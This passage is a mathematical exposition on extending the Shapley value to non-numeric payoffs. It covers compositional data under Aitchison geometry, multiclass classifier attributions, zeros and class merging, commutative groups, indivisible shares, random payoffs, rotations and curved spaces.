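The proof turns any rule $\varphi$ for payoffs in $X$ into a rule for payoffs in $V$. The new rule moves a game from $V$ to $X$, applies $\varphi$ and moves the shares back to $V$. Since $h$ turns $\oplus_h$ into ordinary addition, the new rule is efficient and additive exactly when $\varphi$ is. The same holds for symmetry and the null player axiom, which involve only equality and the zero, and $h$ preserves both. By the uniqueness theorem for vectors, the new rule must be the Shapley value, so $\varphi$ must be the rule above.

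The result also covers ordinary numbers. Let $h(x)=x^3$, so that $x\oplus_h y$ is the cube root of $x^3+y^3$. The bakery's payoffs of 6 and 12 become 216 and 1,728. On this cubed scale, the baker gets $216+\tfrac12\cdot1512=972$ and the driver gets 756. Taking cube roots gives shares of about (9.91, 9.11, 0). These are the only shares that satisfy all four axioms for this addition.

This division wouldn't work for the bakery's income, because the shares total 19 and the till holds only 12. Money has its own addition, because we can put two sums in one till and count them. Firth and Sammut (2023), in *Analysis of composition on the original scale of measurement*, call such quantities extensive and argue that statistical models of them should target arithmetic means. Forecasts can't be pooled and counted like this. We can combine two of them by averaging their probabilities or by multiplying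 them, and each operation is useful for a different purpose.

Different maps can produce the same addition. Following $h$ with an invertible linear map leaves the addition unchanged, so centred log-ratios, isometric log-ratio coordinates and logarithms of ratios to one fixed class all lead to the Shapley composition. Barceló-Vidal and Martín-Fernández (2016), in *The Mathematics of Compositional Analysis*, construct perturbation by carrying addition back through the logarithm. They say that their map may not be the only one possible, but that they know of no others. Cubing every isometric log-ratio coordinate before adding, for example, gives a different addition. There is little reason to use it, but the axioms hold for it too, so they cannot by themselves justify the logarithm.

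The theorem doesn't use distances or angles. They matter only when we interpret the shares, for instance to decide which feature moved the prediction most. By Aitchison's norm, a share of 2.5:1:1 is longer than one of 2:2:1 (0.75 against 0.57). If we use the logarithms of the ratios to class 3 as coordinates and measure Euclidean length, the order reverses (0.92 against 0.98), although the addition is the same. Erb and Ay (2020), in *The Information-Geometric Perspective of Compositional Data Analysis*, point out that information geometry, the study of spaces of probability distributions, has long used the same addition but measures distance with a different metric, the Fisher metric. Beggas (2026), in *The Geometry of Multiclass Classification*, also distinguishes the two metrics.

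### The same prediction on plain probabilities

$F(S)$ is the classifier's output when we know the features in $S$. If we subtract probabilities in the ordinary way, the payoff is $v(S)=F(S)-F(\emptyset)$, a list of $D$ numbers, one per class, that add up to zero. Such lists form a vector space, so by the theorem for vectors, the only rule that satisfies the axioms is to compute the usual Shapley value separately for each class.

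Not every game in that space comes from distributions, because no probability can rise by more than 1. Uniqueness holds even if we apply the axioms only to the games that come from distributions. If the outputs $F(S)$ produce the game $v$, then mixing each of them with the base prediction produces $tv$ for any $t$ between 0 and 1. By additivity, the shares in $v$ are $m$ times the shares in $v/m$ for any whole number $m$. For large $m$, the payoffs in $v/m$ are so small that the pieces $\tfrac1m d_Tu_T$ of $v/m$ and all their partial sums also come from distributions near the uniform one, so Shapley's proof works as before.

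In the example with two features, the ratio of the three class probabilities is 1:1:1 at the base, 4:1:1 with feature 1 alone, 1:2:1 with feature 2 alone and 16:2:1 with both. Feature 1 changes the probability of class 2 from 0.333 to 0.167 when it comes first and from 0.500 to 0.105 when it comes second, an average change of $-0.28$.

| | Shapley composition | Plain probabilities |
|---|---|---|
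| Share of feature 1 | 8:1:1 | (+0.46, −0.28, −0.18) |
| Share of feature 2 | 2:2:1 | (+0.05, +0.05, −0.10) |
| Total | 16:2:1 | (+0.51, −0.23, −0.28) |

The two methods give fairly similar results for feature 2 but different results for feature 1. On the log-ratio scale, feature 1 does not change the ratio of class 2 to class 3, but on plain probabilities it lowers class 2 more than class 3. When feature 1 is added second, it cuts both classes to 21% of their previous probability. Class 2 starts at 0.50 and class 3 at 0.25, so class 2 loses twice as much probability.

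Plain shares are easier to use in decisions because an expected cost is a linear function of the probabilities, so the shares convert directly into money. If class 1 is a fault that costs 1,000 to repair, feature 1 raises the expected cost by 463 and feature 2 raises it by 46. The effect of a share of 8:1:1 depends on the starting probability, since it raises the probability of class 1 from 0.33 to 0.80 but from 0.90 to only 0.99.

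Additivity also means something different on each scale. If an ensemble averages the probabilities of two classifiers, its ordinary Shapley values are the averages of theirs. If it instead averages the scores that go into the softmax function, its Shapley compositions are the averages of theirs, taken by perturbation and powering.

### One class at a time

Noé and colleagues object that if we explain each class separately, the running total from the base to the prediction may leave the simplex. Suppose a class has probability 0.1 at the base, 0.1 if we know only feature 1, 0.9 if we know only feature 2 and 0.1 if we know both. Feature 1 changes the probability by 0 when it comes first and by $-0.8$ when it comes second, so its share is the average, $-0.4$. Adding this share to the base gives $-0.3$, which is not a probability.

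On the log-ratio scale, the same four outputs give feature 1 a share that divides the odds of the class by 9. Applying this share to the base gives a probability of 0.012, but the classifier's output is either 0.1 or 0.9 for every set of known features. Partial sums on this scale are always valid probabilities, which makes them easier to chart, but they need not be predictions the classifier makes.

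A third method works with the log-odds of each class against all the others. Its partial results are always between 0 and 1 for each class, but they may not add up to 1. In the two-feature example, applying the share of feature 1 to the base gives the three classes probabilities of 0.800, 0.098 and 0.114, which add up to 1.01. Applying the share of feature 2 instead gives a total of 0.93. The map to log-odds is one-to-one, but it sends the simplex to a curved surface in $D$-dimensional space, and the sum of two points on that surface generally lies off it.

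The method of Utkin and colleagues uses only how far the prediction moves, so it can hide a disagreement between features. Suppose the base prediction is uniform over three classes, feature 1 alone gives 1:4:1, feature 2 alone gives 1:1:4, and both together give 1:4:4. If distance from the base is measured by relative entropy, each feature alone has a payoff of 0.231 and the pair has 0.134, so by symmetry each feature gets 0.067. These equal values hide the fact that feature 1 favours class 2 while feature 2 favours class 3. The Shapley compositions, 1:4:1 for feature 1 and 1:1:4 for feature 2, show this difference.

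*From Log-Odds to Shapley Values* (Lemaire and Clérot, 2026) makes a similar point about adding up the absolute values of a feature's shares over all classes. It studies naive Bayes classifiers, which treat the features as independent within each class and multiply their likelihoods. With two classes, a feature's Shapley value on the log-odds scale is its log-likelihood ratio minus the average of that ratio over the data, so two inputs are as far apart in their Shapley values as in their log-likelihood ratios. With more classes, this holds only if we keep each feature's shares for the different classes separate.

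The log-ratio scale works especially well for naive Bayes. By Bayes's rule, each feature perturbs the prediction by its likelihoods, whichever features we already know, so its contribution is the same in every order of joining. On plain probabilities, a feature's contribution depends on which features joined before it.

### The game changes with the scale

So far both methods have used the same coalition outputs. In practice the outputs differ too, because $F(S)$ is an average over the unknown features, and Noé and colleagues take this average in log-ratio coordinates. Firth and Sammut describe the same difference in regression, where one can model the logarithm of a mean or the mean of a logarithm.

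Suppose a classifier has one feature with three equally likely values, and the predicted probabilities of a class for those values are 0.99, 0.50 and 0.745. The arithmetic mean of these predictions is 0.745. The mean in log-ratio coordinates is about 0.87, because it gives more weight to predictions near certainty. If we observe the third value, the feature is null on plain probabilities, since the prediction equals the mean. On the log-ratio scale the feature is evidence against the class, because it lowers the probability from 0.87 to 0.745.

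If the classifier is accurate, the arithmetic mean is the right forecast for someone who doesn't know the feature, because the class occurs in 74.5% of cases. The correct probability is not 0.87, whether or not the feature is known. More generally, averaging an accurate classifier's probabilities over the unknown features gives the correct class probabilities for someone who knows only the other features.

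One can combine the two methods by using arithmetic means for the outputs $F(S)$ and perturbation for the shares. For an accurate classifier, the payoff of $S$ is then the normalised likelihood of the known features under each class, which is exactly the evidence those features provide. All four axioms still hold for games. But the shares are no longer linear in the classifier, a property Noé and colleagues require, because the arithmetic mean of a product is generally not the product of the means.

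### Zeros

A classifier that bases its probabilities on the ten most similar training examples gives a class probability zero if none of the ten belongs to it. Ordinary subtraction still works in this case. If a feature takes the prediction from 1:1:1 to 1:1:0, its contribution is $(+\tfrac16,+\tfrac16,-\tfrac13)$. With perturbation, the contribution has no finite log-ratio coordinates. Avoiding logarithms doesn't solve the problem, because multiplication by zero cannot be undone. If one feature rules out a class and a second feature is then added, the second feature's contribution to that class is $0/0$.

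The usual remedy is to replace zeros with small positive numbers, but the results then depend heavily on the number chosen. The contribution 1:1:0.001 has norm 5.6 and 1:1:0.000001 has norm 11.3, so the smaller replacement doubles the feature's apparent importance. Firth and Sammut raise this objection to log-ratio methods in general, and their own method avoids it by targeting arithmetic means.

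Whether it is reasonable to replace a zero depends on why it occurs. An outcome seen in none of ten similar examples may still have a small positive probability, just as a laboratory may fail to detect a trace of a mineral. But some zeros are structural, meaning that the quantity really is zero. Greenacre, Grunsky and colleagues (2022), in *Aitchison's Compositional Data Analysis 40 Years On*, give the example of a time-use survey, where replacing the zero for someone without a job invents working time to suit the method. *Testing for a common subspace in compositional datasets with structural zeros* (2025) also rejects replacement in such cases. Softmax never outputs an exact zero, so the problem does not arise for most neural networks.

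### Dropping classes and merging them

We can reduce the number of classes in two natural ways. If we learn that a class is impossible, we drop it and renormalise. If the difference between two classes doesn't matter, we merge them and add their probabilities. With perturbation, we get the same result whether we drop a class before or after adding two distributions. With three or more classes, perturbation is essentially the only addition with this property.

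To prove this, suppose that an addition on the open simplex has a neutral element and respects dropping. If we drop every class except $i$ and $j$, only their ratio remains. So the log-ratio of $i$ to $j$ in the sum of $x$ and $y$ is a function $g_{ij}(a,c)$ of the corresponding log-ratios $a$ in $x$ and $c$ in $y$. The log-ratio of $i$ to $k$ is the log-ratio of $i$ to $j$ plus that of $j$ to $k$, and hence

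$$g_{ik}(a+b,\;c+d)=g_{ij}(a,c)+g_{jk}(b,d).$$

Setting $b=d=0$, and then $a=c=0$, shows that the three functions differ only by constants. Each is therefore a constant plus an additive function of $a$ plus an additive function of $c$. Adding the neutral element on either side changes nothing, so both additive functions are the identity. Hence $g_{ij}(a,c)=a+c-e_{ij}$, where $e_{ij}$ is the log-ratio in the neutral element. If the neutral element is the uniform distribution, which treats all classes alike, then $e_{ij}=0$ and the addition is perturbation.

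The same argument, applied to merging classes, leads to ordinary addition. If addition respects merging, the probability of a set of classes in the sum of $x$ and $y$ depends only on the set's probabilities $a$ in $x$ and $c$ in $y$. Probabilities of disjoint sets add up, as log-ratios did before, so the probability in the sum must be $a+c-e$, where $e$ is the set's probability in the neutral element. This exceeds 1 when $a$ and $c$ are close enough to 1. So no addition on the open simplex respects merging, and a method that does must allow sums outside the simplex.

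For the features with outputs 1:4:1 and 1:1:4 alone and 1:4:4 together, the log-odds shares for class 1 against the rest depend on whether we merge classes 2 and 3 before or after computing the shares. If we merge first, the odds are 1:2 at the base, 1:5 with either feature and 1:8 with both. The features are interchangeable and together divide the odds by 4, so each changes the base-2 logarithm of the odds by $-1$. If we compute the shares first, each feature's share takes the base to odds of 1:5, a change of about $-1.32$. These changes add up to about $-2.64$, but the actual change is $-2$. With ordinary addition of probabilities, each feature changes the probability of class 1 by $-\tfrac19$ in either order.

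Lemaire and Clérot's extension to several classes has the same difficulty. To compare one class with the rest, they must assume that the features are also independent within the merged class, which does not follow from independence within each original class. In this example, with likelihoods 1:4:1 and 1:1:4 and equal priors, the assumption gives each feature a likelihood ratio of 1:2.5, which is again the change of $-1.32$.

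Merging classes by geometric means instead of sums would make the two calculations agree, because the logarithm of a geometric mean is linear in the logarithms of the probabilities. But the geometric mean of two class probabilities is not the probability of "class 2 or class 3", and Erb and Ay note that it has no straightforward probabilistic interpretation. The balances that Noé and colleagues use for pictures with many classes are ratios of such means, not of summed probabilities.

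If the merged classes keep a constant ratio in every coalition's output, merging them before or after computing the shares gives the same result, but the norms still change. In the earlier two-feature example, splitting class 3 into equal halves turns the shares 8:1:1 and 2:2:1 into 8:1:1:1 and 2:2:1:1. Their norms rise from 1.70 to 1.80 and from 0.57 to 0.69, so feature 2 looks relatively more important even though only the class labels have changed. Greenacre and colleagues describe a similar effect in data analysis, where dividing one component into ten equal parts multiplies its contribution to the variance by ten, and they recommend weighting the components to correct for it.

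### The debate about Aitchison's geometry

The case for log-ratios in statistics rests on three principles, which *A critical comparison of handling zeros in high-dimensional compositional count data* (2026) lists: results should not depend on the total, the order of the components, or which other components are in the data. The third principle, subcompositional coherence, is the statistical counterpart of respecting dropping. Greenacre and colleagues illustrate it with soil samples from Northern Ireland. The proportions of lanthanum and yttrium have a correlation of 0.48 when the analysis covers all 52 elements, but $-0.34$ when it covers only the nine rare earths. The ratio of the two elements is the same in both analyses.

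Critics such as Scealy and Welsh reply that the principles exclude every method except Aitchison's by design. Barceló-Vidal and Martín-Fernández answer that coherence is not an extra demand, because they define a composition as the class of all lists proportional to a given one, so ratios are all the information it contains. *Tree-Structured Orthonormal Decomposition of the Aitchison Simplex* (2026) connects this definition with neural networks, where adding the same constant to every score leaves the softmax output unchanged. But this invariance does not select an addition, since normalised probabilities are also the same for all proportional lists, and one can subtract them. Perturbation comes from requiring that the operation respect the dropping of components.

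Firth and Sammut reject coherence as a requirement on data. They compare it to the assumption in models of choice that the odds between two options do not depend on what else is available, which suits some applications and not others. They also think it belongs in a model of the true proportions, since measurements contain errors. Measurement error matters less for a classifier, whose outputs are exact inputs to the Shapley calculation. Their first objection still applies, because whether to respect dropping or merging depends on what someone wants to do with the forecast.

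Much of the remaining criticism concerns isometric log-ratio coordinates. Greenacre and colleagues find them hard to interpret and object to authors who treat them as compulsory. Aitchison himself warned against the "pure-mathematical trap" of assuming that every problem must depend on the geometric structure of the simplex. These points do not affect the Shapley composition itself, but they are a reason for caution about norms and cosines. The objections about zeros and merging do affect the shares. *The chiPower transformation* (2022) gives coherence as the main advantage of log-ratios and lists zeros and interpretation as the main disadvantages.

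Greenacre and colleagues argue that approximate coherence is enough in practice and suggest power transformations, which allow zeros. One such transformation replaces each proportion $p$ by $(p^\beta-1)/\beta$, which is $p-1$ for $\beta=1$ and tends to $\ln p$ as $\beta$ tends to 0. Shapley values can therefore be computed on a continuous range of scales between plain probabilities and logarithms. In the two-feature example, feature 1 lowers class 2 by 1.54 times as much as class 3 on plain probabilities, by 1.25 times as much with $\beta=\tfrac12$, and by the same amount on the logarithmic scale. For every $\beta$ above 0, the transformed outputs are vectors, and exactly one rule again satisfies the four axioms.

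## Payoffs that cannot be freely added, subtracted or divided

All the payoffs so far were vectors or could be turned into vectors by a one-to-one map. Other payoffs can't be treated this way. A seat in parliament can't be split in half, a turn of 180 degrees has two different halves (90 and 270 degrees), and the result of two rotations in space can depend on their order. Each of these spaces lacks something that Shapley's proof uses, and the axioms fail in a different way in each.

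### When an equal share exists

Suppose first that we can add and subtract payoffs but perhaps not divide them. The payoffs then form a commutative group, so the order of addition does not matter, there is a zero, and every payoff has a negative. Computing dividends takes only addition and subtraction, so every game is still a sum of games $w\,u_T$. The four axioms still make sense, but we have yet to check whether any rule satisfies them.

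In a game $w\,u_T$ where $T$ has $k$ members, players outside $T$ get zero, as before, and the members get equal shares that add up to $w$. If $a(w)$ is a member's share, then $k\,a(w)=w$, so every payoff $w$ must have at least one $k$th part.

Additivity shows that it cannot have two. Since $a(x+y)=a(x)+a(y)$, we get $a(kx)=k\,a(x)=x$ for every payoff $x$. So if $kx=ky$, then $x=a(kx)=a(ky)=y$.

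Conversely, suppose every payoff has exactly one $k$th part for every $k$ up to $n$. Then splitting each dividend equally among the members of its coalition gives a rule that satisfies the axioms. The rule is additive because the $k$th parts of $x$ and $y$ add up to a $k$th part of $x+y$, and $x+y$ has only one. The other three axioms hold as they do for numbers.

A rule with the four axioms exists for $n$ players if and only if we can divide every payoff by each whole number $k$ from 1 to $n$ in exactly one way. The rule is then unique. For this to hold for every number of players, we must be able to multiply payoffs by every fraction, which makes them a vector space over the rational numbers.

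| Payoffs | Halving | Rule for two players |
|---|---|---|
| Real numbers | 1 has one half, ½ | exists |
| Whole numbers | 1 has no half | does not exist |
| Angles | 180° has two halves, 90° and 270° | does not exist |
| Shifts of the weekday | 1 day has one half, 4 days | exists |

If payoffs must be whole numbers, the axioms can conflict in a single game, because two interchangeable players cannot split 1 equally. With angles, the axioms conflict only when we compare games. Suppose two players turn a dial by 180 degrees together and not at all separately. Shares of 90 degrees each satisfy efficiency, symmetry and the null player axiom, and so do shares of 270 degrees each. If we double the game, the pair turns the dial by 360 degrees, which is the same as not turning it. Both players are now null and must get 0. But additivity requires each of them to get twice 90 or twice 270 degrees,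 and as angles both equal 180 degrees.

If we know the full amount of turning, we can avoid the problem by recording it as an ordinary number, which keeps 360 distinct from 0. If we know only where the dial ends up, we have to choose a number for each position, and the choice affects the shares. Suppose two players each turn the dial by 100 degrees alone and by 200 degrees together. This is the game $100u_1+100u_2$, so each should get 100. If we write positions as numbers between −180 and 180, the 200 becomes −160, and the ordinary Shapley value gives each player −80.

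The last row of the table shows that the axioms can hold even when the resulting payoffs mean little. A shift of seven days leaves the weekday unchanged, so two shifts of four days add up to a shift of one day. Two equal players who together move a meeting from Monday to Tuesday must therefore each get a shift of four days. The rule satisfies all four axioms for up to six players but fails for seven, because seven equal shares always add up to no shift.

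### Indivisible units

Without division, we have to give up an axiom. Giving each player their marginal contribution in one fixed order uses only addition and subtraction, so it works in every commutative group and violates only symmetry. Summing each player's marginal contributions over all $n!$ orders, without dividing by $n!$, violates only efficiency.

Czarnecki, Korniak and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Indivisible Payoffs through Shapley Value*, look for a rule that allocates payoffs in whole units, such as committee seats or kidney transplants. They give up symmetry, which is impossible in $u_{12}$. They also give up additivity, which is possible but unattractive because if player 1 gets the single unit in $u_{12}$, player 1 must also get both units in $2u_{12}$. Instead, they require each player's share to be the Shapley value rounded either down or up. The null player axiom follows,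 since a Shapley value of 0 needs no rounding.

The rule for choosing whose share to round up matters. In the game $2u_{123}+u_{45}$, players 1, 2 and 3 have Shapley values of 2/3 and players 4 and 5 have ½. Giving the three units to the players with the largest shares would leave players 4 and 5 with nothing, although together they can earn a unit without the others. Czarnecki and colleagues instead hand out the units one at a time and update the game after each. If player 1 gets the first unit and leaves, the remaining game is $u_{23}+u_{45}$. If player 2 gets the second, the remaining game is $u_{45}$, so the last unit goes to player 4 or 5.

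Their method works best in whole-number games where a player's contribution never falls as the coalition grows. In these games it always gives each coalition at least what it can earn by itself, and no other whole-unit division that does this within the rounding limits is closer to the Shapley value. In other games, there may be no whole-unit division that gives every coalition this much. For example, if four players earn 1 for every complete pair, the only division that gives each pair at least 1 gives each player ½.

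A lottery satisfies more of the axioms. It draws an order of joining at random and gives each player their marginal contribution in that order. In every draw, the shares are whole units that add up to $v(N)$, and null players get nothing. The shares are also additive if the same order is used for both games. Interchangeable players may get different amounts, but they have the same chance of each amount. The lottery works in every commutative group, including angles.

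Another such lottery gives each dividend to a randomly chosen member of its coalition. In the 300 game, where player 1 can obtain 300 with either of two others, player 1 gets either 0 or 300 under a random order, but sometimes gets 600 under random dividends. The average is 200 under both.

### Games in which only some coalitions can form

Forré and Jansma's uniqueness theorem requires that we can multiply payoffs by certain fractions. When all coalitions of $n$ players can form, these are ½, ⅓ and so on down to $1/n$, which is the divisibility condition above. The derivation above also shows that no rule can satisfy the four axioms unless this condition holds. Forré and Jansma describe their results as covering payoffs in any commutative group, which is right for dividends but not for the uniqueness theorem.

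Their theorem also covers games where some coalitions cannot form. They draw the possible coalitions as a diagram with the single players at the bottom and arrows from each coalition to the next larger ones. A coalition's dividend is its payoff minus the dividends of all the coalitions below it.

In one example, players $a$, $b$ and $c$ each earn 1 alone, $a$ and $b$ together earn 2, and all three earn 7. No other pair can form. The pair's dividend is 0 and the full group's is 4. The classical axioms do not determine how to divide this 4. Symmetry requires that $a$ and $b$ get the same amount, but it does not relate their share to $c$'s, because $c$ occupies a different place in the diagram. Ulrich Faigle and colleagues had earlier extended the Shapley value by averaging contributions over the routes up the diagram, which gives total shares of $(\tfrac53,\tfrac53,\tfrac{11}3)$. Forré and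 Jansma's rule gives each player $\tfrac73$. Both rules satisfy the classical axioms.

Forré and Jansma use three axioms instead. One is linearity. The second, called weak elements, lets us delete a coalition with zero dividend without changing anyone's share, provided we replace each path through it with a direct arrow. The third, called flat hierarchy, applies to diagrams that contain only single players and top-level coalitions. It divides a top coalition's dividend in proportion to the number of arrows from each player. In the example, deleting the pair leaves one arrow from each player to the full group, so each gets $\tfrac43$ of the 4. In general, a player's share of a coalition's dividend is the fraction of upward paths to that coalition that start from the player. When all coalitions can form, every member of a coalition has the same number of paths to it, and the rule is the Shapley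 value. Efficiency, symmetry and the null player axiom follow from the three new axioms.

The weak elements axiom does not guarantee that a new coalition that achieves nothing leaves the payout unchanged, although Forré and Jansma defend it on that ground. Suppose that three players can work only as a full group, so that each gets a third. If $a$ and $b$ then form a pair, and $a$ and $c$ another, both with zero dividends, $a$ has two paths to the full group and the others have one each, so $a$'s share rises to one half. Deleting the pairs doesn't restore the equal split, because the paths through them remain as arrows.

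Efficiency also changes its meaning when a diagram has several top coalitions. In another example, two players can divide two puzzles between them in two ways, one worth 4 and the other worth 5. Alone, the players earn 2 and 1. The dividends of the two ways are therefore 1 and 2, and the players' shares are 3.5 and 2.5. These shares add up to 6, the sum of all the dividends, but the players can divide the puzzles in only one of the two ways, so they can earn at most 5.

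### Random payoffs

If the payoffs are random variables that depend on the same chance events, we can add, subtract and divide them outcome by outcome, so they form a vector space and the theorem for vectors applies. Chau, Muandet and Sejdinovic (2023), in *Explaining the Uncertain*, prove it directly by following Shapley's original argument. Their axioms are symmetry, additivity and the carrier axiom, which they call efficiency. The carrier axiom covers null players, unlike the theorem of Noé and colleagues about distributions. The paper allows the empty coalition any constant payoff, but the carrier axiom forces that constant to be zero.

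Each share is now a random variable. Taking the mean is a linear operation, so the mean of a player's share is the Shapley value of the mean payoffs. Variance is not linear, and Chau and colleagues show that the variance of a player's share need not be the Shapley value of the variances. Suppose player 1 alone earns a random amount $X$ with mean 0 and variance 1. Player 2 earns nothing alone but can cancel the risk, so the pair earns 0. The shares are $X/2$ and $-X/2$, each with variance ¼. If we treat the variances as the payoffs (1 for player 1, 0 for player 2 and 0 for the pair), the Shapley value is ½ for player 1 and −½ for player 2. These values measure how much risk each player adds to or removes from the joint payoff, not how uncertain each player's share is.

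Chau and colleagues apply the theorem to Gaussian processes, models that give a normally distributed prediction instead of a single number. The payoffs are then jointly normal, as are the shares, so each input feature's contribution has its own margin of uncertainty.

The argument fails if we know only the distribution of each payoff and not how the payoffs depend on each other. For example, if two payoffs are each 0 or 1 with equal probability, their difference is always 0 when the same coin toss decides both, but not when separate tosses do. We could assume independence and define the sum of two distributions as the distribution of the sum of two independent quantities. This addition is commutative and has a zero, the payoff that is certainly 0. But it has no subtraction, because adding an independent quantity never removes uncertainty.

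Some random payoffs also cannot be divided into two independent, identically distributed parts. Take a payoff that is 0 or 1 with equal chance. If a part could take the value $a$, the sum could be $2a$, so $a$ would have to be 0 or ½. If both values were possible, the sum would sometimes be ½, and if only one were possible, the sum would be certain. Two interchangeable players therefore cannot split this payoff into independent shares with the same distribution.

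Normal distributions can be halved because their means and variances add. We can apply the Shapley value to the means and variances, but the result may not be a distribution. In the example where player 2 cancels the risk, player 2 would need a variance of −½. When payoffs are given only as distributions, symmetry and the null player axiom still make sense because they require only equality and a zero. Efficiency and additivity make sense once we assume independence, but no rule satisfies all four axioms.

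### Sharing a payoff before anyone knows it

Two firms that start a joint research project may have to sign a contract before they know the profit, so they can agree only on fractions of it. Timmer, Borm and Tijs study this case in *On Three Shapley-Like Solutions for Cooperative Games with Random Payoffs* (2000). The payoff of each coalition $S$ is a non-negative random variable $R(S)$, and every player must receive a multiple of $R(N)$, the payoff of the coalition of all players. Players may value risk differently, so they may disagree about what fraction of $R(N)$ is worth as much as a guaranteed payment of 1.

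For numerical payoffs, the Shapley value can be computed by averaging marginal contributions, by splitting each coalition's dividend equally among its members, or by averaging over all ways of giving each whole dividend to one member. Timmer and colleagues extend these methods to random payoffs, converting amounts at each player's own rates, and call the results the marginal, dividend and selector values. The three values agree in two-player games and when all players have the same linear preferences, so that half an amount is always worth half as much.

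In general they differ. In one of their examples, three players earn nothing alone, every pair earns a guaranteed 1, and the full group earns a random amount $R(N)$ between 3 and 7, with mean 5. Players 1 and 3 care only about the mean, so a guaranteed 1 is worth a fifth of $R(N)$ to them. Player 2 finds a guaranteed 1 as good as half of $R(N)$, and a guaranteed ½ as good as 0.445 of it. The fractions of $R(N)$ are as follows.

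| Rule | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal value | 0.283 | 0.433 | 0.283 | 1 |
| Dividend value | 0.103 | 0.794 | 0.103 | 1 |
| Selector value | 0.103 | 0.403 | 0.103 | 0.609 |

The shares printed in the 2000 paper are different because they fit a joint payoff with mean 2.5, but they also differ between the three rules. The rules give different shares because of player 2's exchange rate. The dividend value halves a pair's payoff of 1 and then converts it, which gives player 2 a fraction of 0.445. The selector value converts the whole 1 and then halves the result, which gives 0.25, so its shares add up to less than the whole payoff.

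Efficiency, symmetry and the null player axiom keep their meaning here, though symmetry must require the two players to have the same preferences. Additivity is harder to carry over, because a player who gets a third of one project and half of another usually does not have a fixed fraction of the two combined. Timmer and colleagues instead characterise the marginal value using Young's strong monotonicity when players have identical linear preferences, and using Myerson's balanced contributions when there are only two players.

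### Shares that are distributions of changes

Franceschi, Donini and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Probabilistic Models with Distributional Values*, explain classifiers and other models whose output is a distribution, and they keep the randomness of that output. To subtract one output from another, they use the same random noise to produce the outcome for every coalition of features. For example, if a coalition's output is 1 with probability $\pi_S$, they draw one number $\varepsilon$ uniformly between 0 and 1 and set the outcome to 1 whenever $\varepsilon\le\pi_S$. A feature that never changes the probability then never changes the outcome. With separate draws, such a feature would seem to change the outcome half of the time when the probability is 1/2.

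Distributional values also avoid division, because they do not average over coalitions. A feature's share is the change it causes when both the noise and the coalition it joins are random. Suppose two features each produce a 1 alone and a 0 together. Their ordinary Shapley values are both 0, but their distributional values are +1 or −1 with equal probability, which shows that each feature changes the outcome every time it joins.

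The axioms hold in weaker forms. Null players get 0 with certainty, and interchangeable players get the same distribution. Efficiency holds only after we average the shares over coalitions. A mixture property replaces additivity. If a game is $v'$ with probability $\pi$ and $v''$ otherwise, its shares mix those of $v'$ and $v''$ in the same proportions. This suits a classifier that picks one of several models at random. Franceschi and colleagues prove these properties but do not state a uniqueness theorem, and the properties are not enough to prove one. Giving each dividend to a random member of its coalition also satisfies all of them, but it can give a feature a share larger than any change the feature could cause.

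The shares also depend on how the noise generates the outcomes, although Franceschi and colleagues state that they do not. Suppose a feature changes the probabilities of classes A, B and C from $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12,0)$ to $(0,\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$. If we draw a uniform number between 0 and 1 and give each class an interval as long as its probability, in the order A, B, C, the feature always changes the class, from A to B or from B to C. If we assign the intervals in the order B, A, C, it changes the class only half of the time. Franceschi and colleagues add independent noise to each class's score and pick the highest, which gives a change two thirds of the time. All three methods produce the same class probabilities and the same average shares, but they differ in how often the feature changes the class.

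### Rotations

We can combine rotations in three dimensions by performing one after another, and every rotation has an inverse, but the order matters. If we rotate a book a quarter turn about a vertical axis and then a quarter turn about a horizontal one, it ends up in a different position than if we reverse the order.

When payoffs are rotations, symmetry and the null player axiom keep their meaning, with "no rotation" as the zero. A marginal contribution has two versions, because the rotation that takes $v(S)$ to $v(S\cup\{i\})$ can be applied before or after $v(S)$. The efficiency axiom needs a stated order for combining the shares, because they may combine to $v(N)$ in one order and not in another. If the players join in a fixed order and each contribution is applied after the previous ones, the contributions combine to $v(N)$.

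Additivity is incompatible with efficiency and the null player property, even without symmetry. Let the combined game $vw$ give each coalition the rotation $v(S)w(S)$, and suppose that efficiency multiplies the shares in the order 1, 2 and so on. Take two rotations with $gh\neq hg$, and let $v=h\,u_2$ and $w=g\,u_1$. Player 2 gets $h$ in $v$ and player 1 gets $g$ in $w$, because all other players are null in each game. By additivity, player 1 gets $g$ and player 2 gets $h$ in the combined game, so the shares multiply to $gh$. But the payoff of all players together is $v(N)w(N)=hg$, which contradicts efficiency. If efficiency uses the opposite order, the same argument works with the two games swapped.

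Efficiency, the null player axiom and additivity can therefore all hold for two or more players only if all payoffs commute. Rotations about a single axis commute, but they are angles, and halving an angle does not give a unique result.

### Curved spaces

On a curved space such as the surface of a sphere, two points have a distance but no sum. *Bayesian Global Fréchet Regression via Weak Conditional Expectations* (2026) points out that without the operations of a vector space, statistical methods must rely on distances alone. The usual substitute for an average is the Fréchet mean, the point with the smallest average squared distance to the data. *Fréchet single index models for object response regression* (2021) notes that there may be no Fréchet mean or more than one, although there is exactly one in some curved spaces, including those with negative curvature. On a sphere, every point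 on the equator is a Fréchet mean of the north and south poles.

The Shapley value needs differences as well as averages, because a marginal contribution is a difference between two payoffs. *Fréchet Geodesic Boosting* (2025), which introduces a prediction method for such outputs, replaces this difference with the distance between the payoffs with and without the player. A player's share is the usual weighted average of these distances. The rule gives zero to null players and equal shares to interchangeable ones, but it is not efficient. In any order of joining, the distances add up to the length of the path from $v(\emptyset)$ to $v(N)$, which is usually longer than the direct distance. For example, if two players each earn 1 alone and 0 together, each gets 1, although the total payoff is 0. The shares are never negative, so they also don't show whether two players move the payoff in the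 same direction or in opposite directions.

We can keep directions by choosing a base point and describing every other point by the direction and length of the shortest path to it from the base. This turns payoffs into vectors in the tangent space, the flat space that touches the curved one at the base point. The theorem for vectors then gives exactly one rule. On spaces with no positive curvature and no holes, every point corresponds to exactly one vector, so this one-to-one map again supplies an addition. On a sphere, many shortest paths lead from the base to the point opposite it, and a sum of vectors can be long enough to wrap around the sphere.

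Even where the map works well, the rule depends on the base point. Suppose the payoffs are places on Earth. The empty coalition is at the north pole. Player 1 alone moves the payoff to the equator at longitude 0, and player 2 moves it to the equator at 90 degrees east, with or without player 1. The three places are all 90 degrees apart. If the base point is the north pole, player 1's share is a vector of length 45 and player 2's has length 101. If the base point is the place at 90 degrees east, both shares have length 64. On a flat surface, both base points would give the same shares, because moving the base point shifts all the vectors equally and leaves their differences unchanged.

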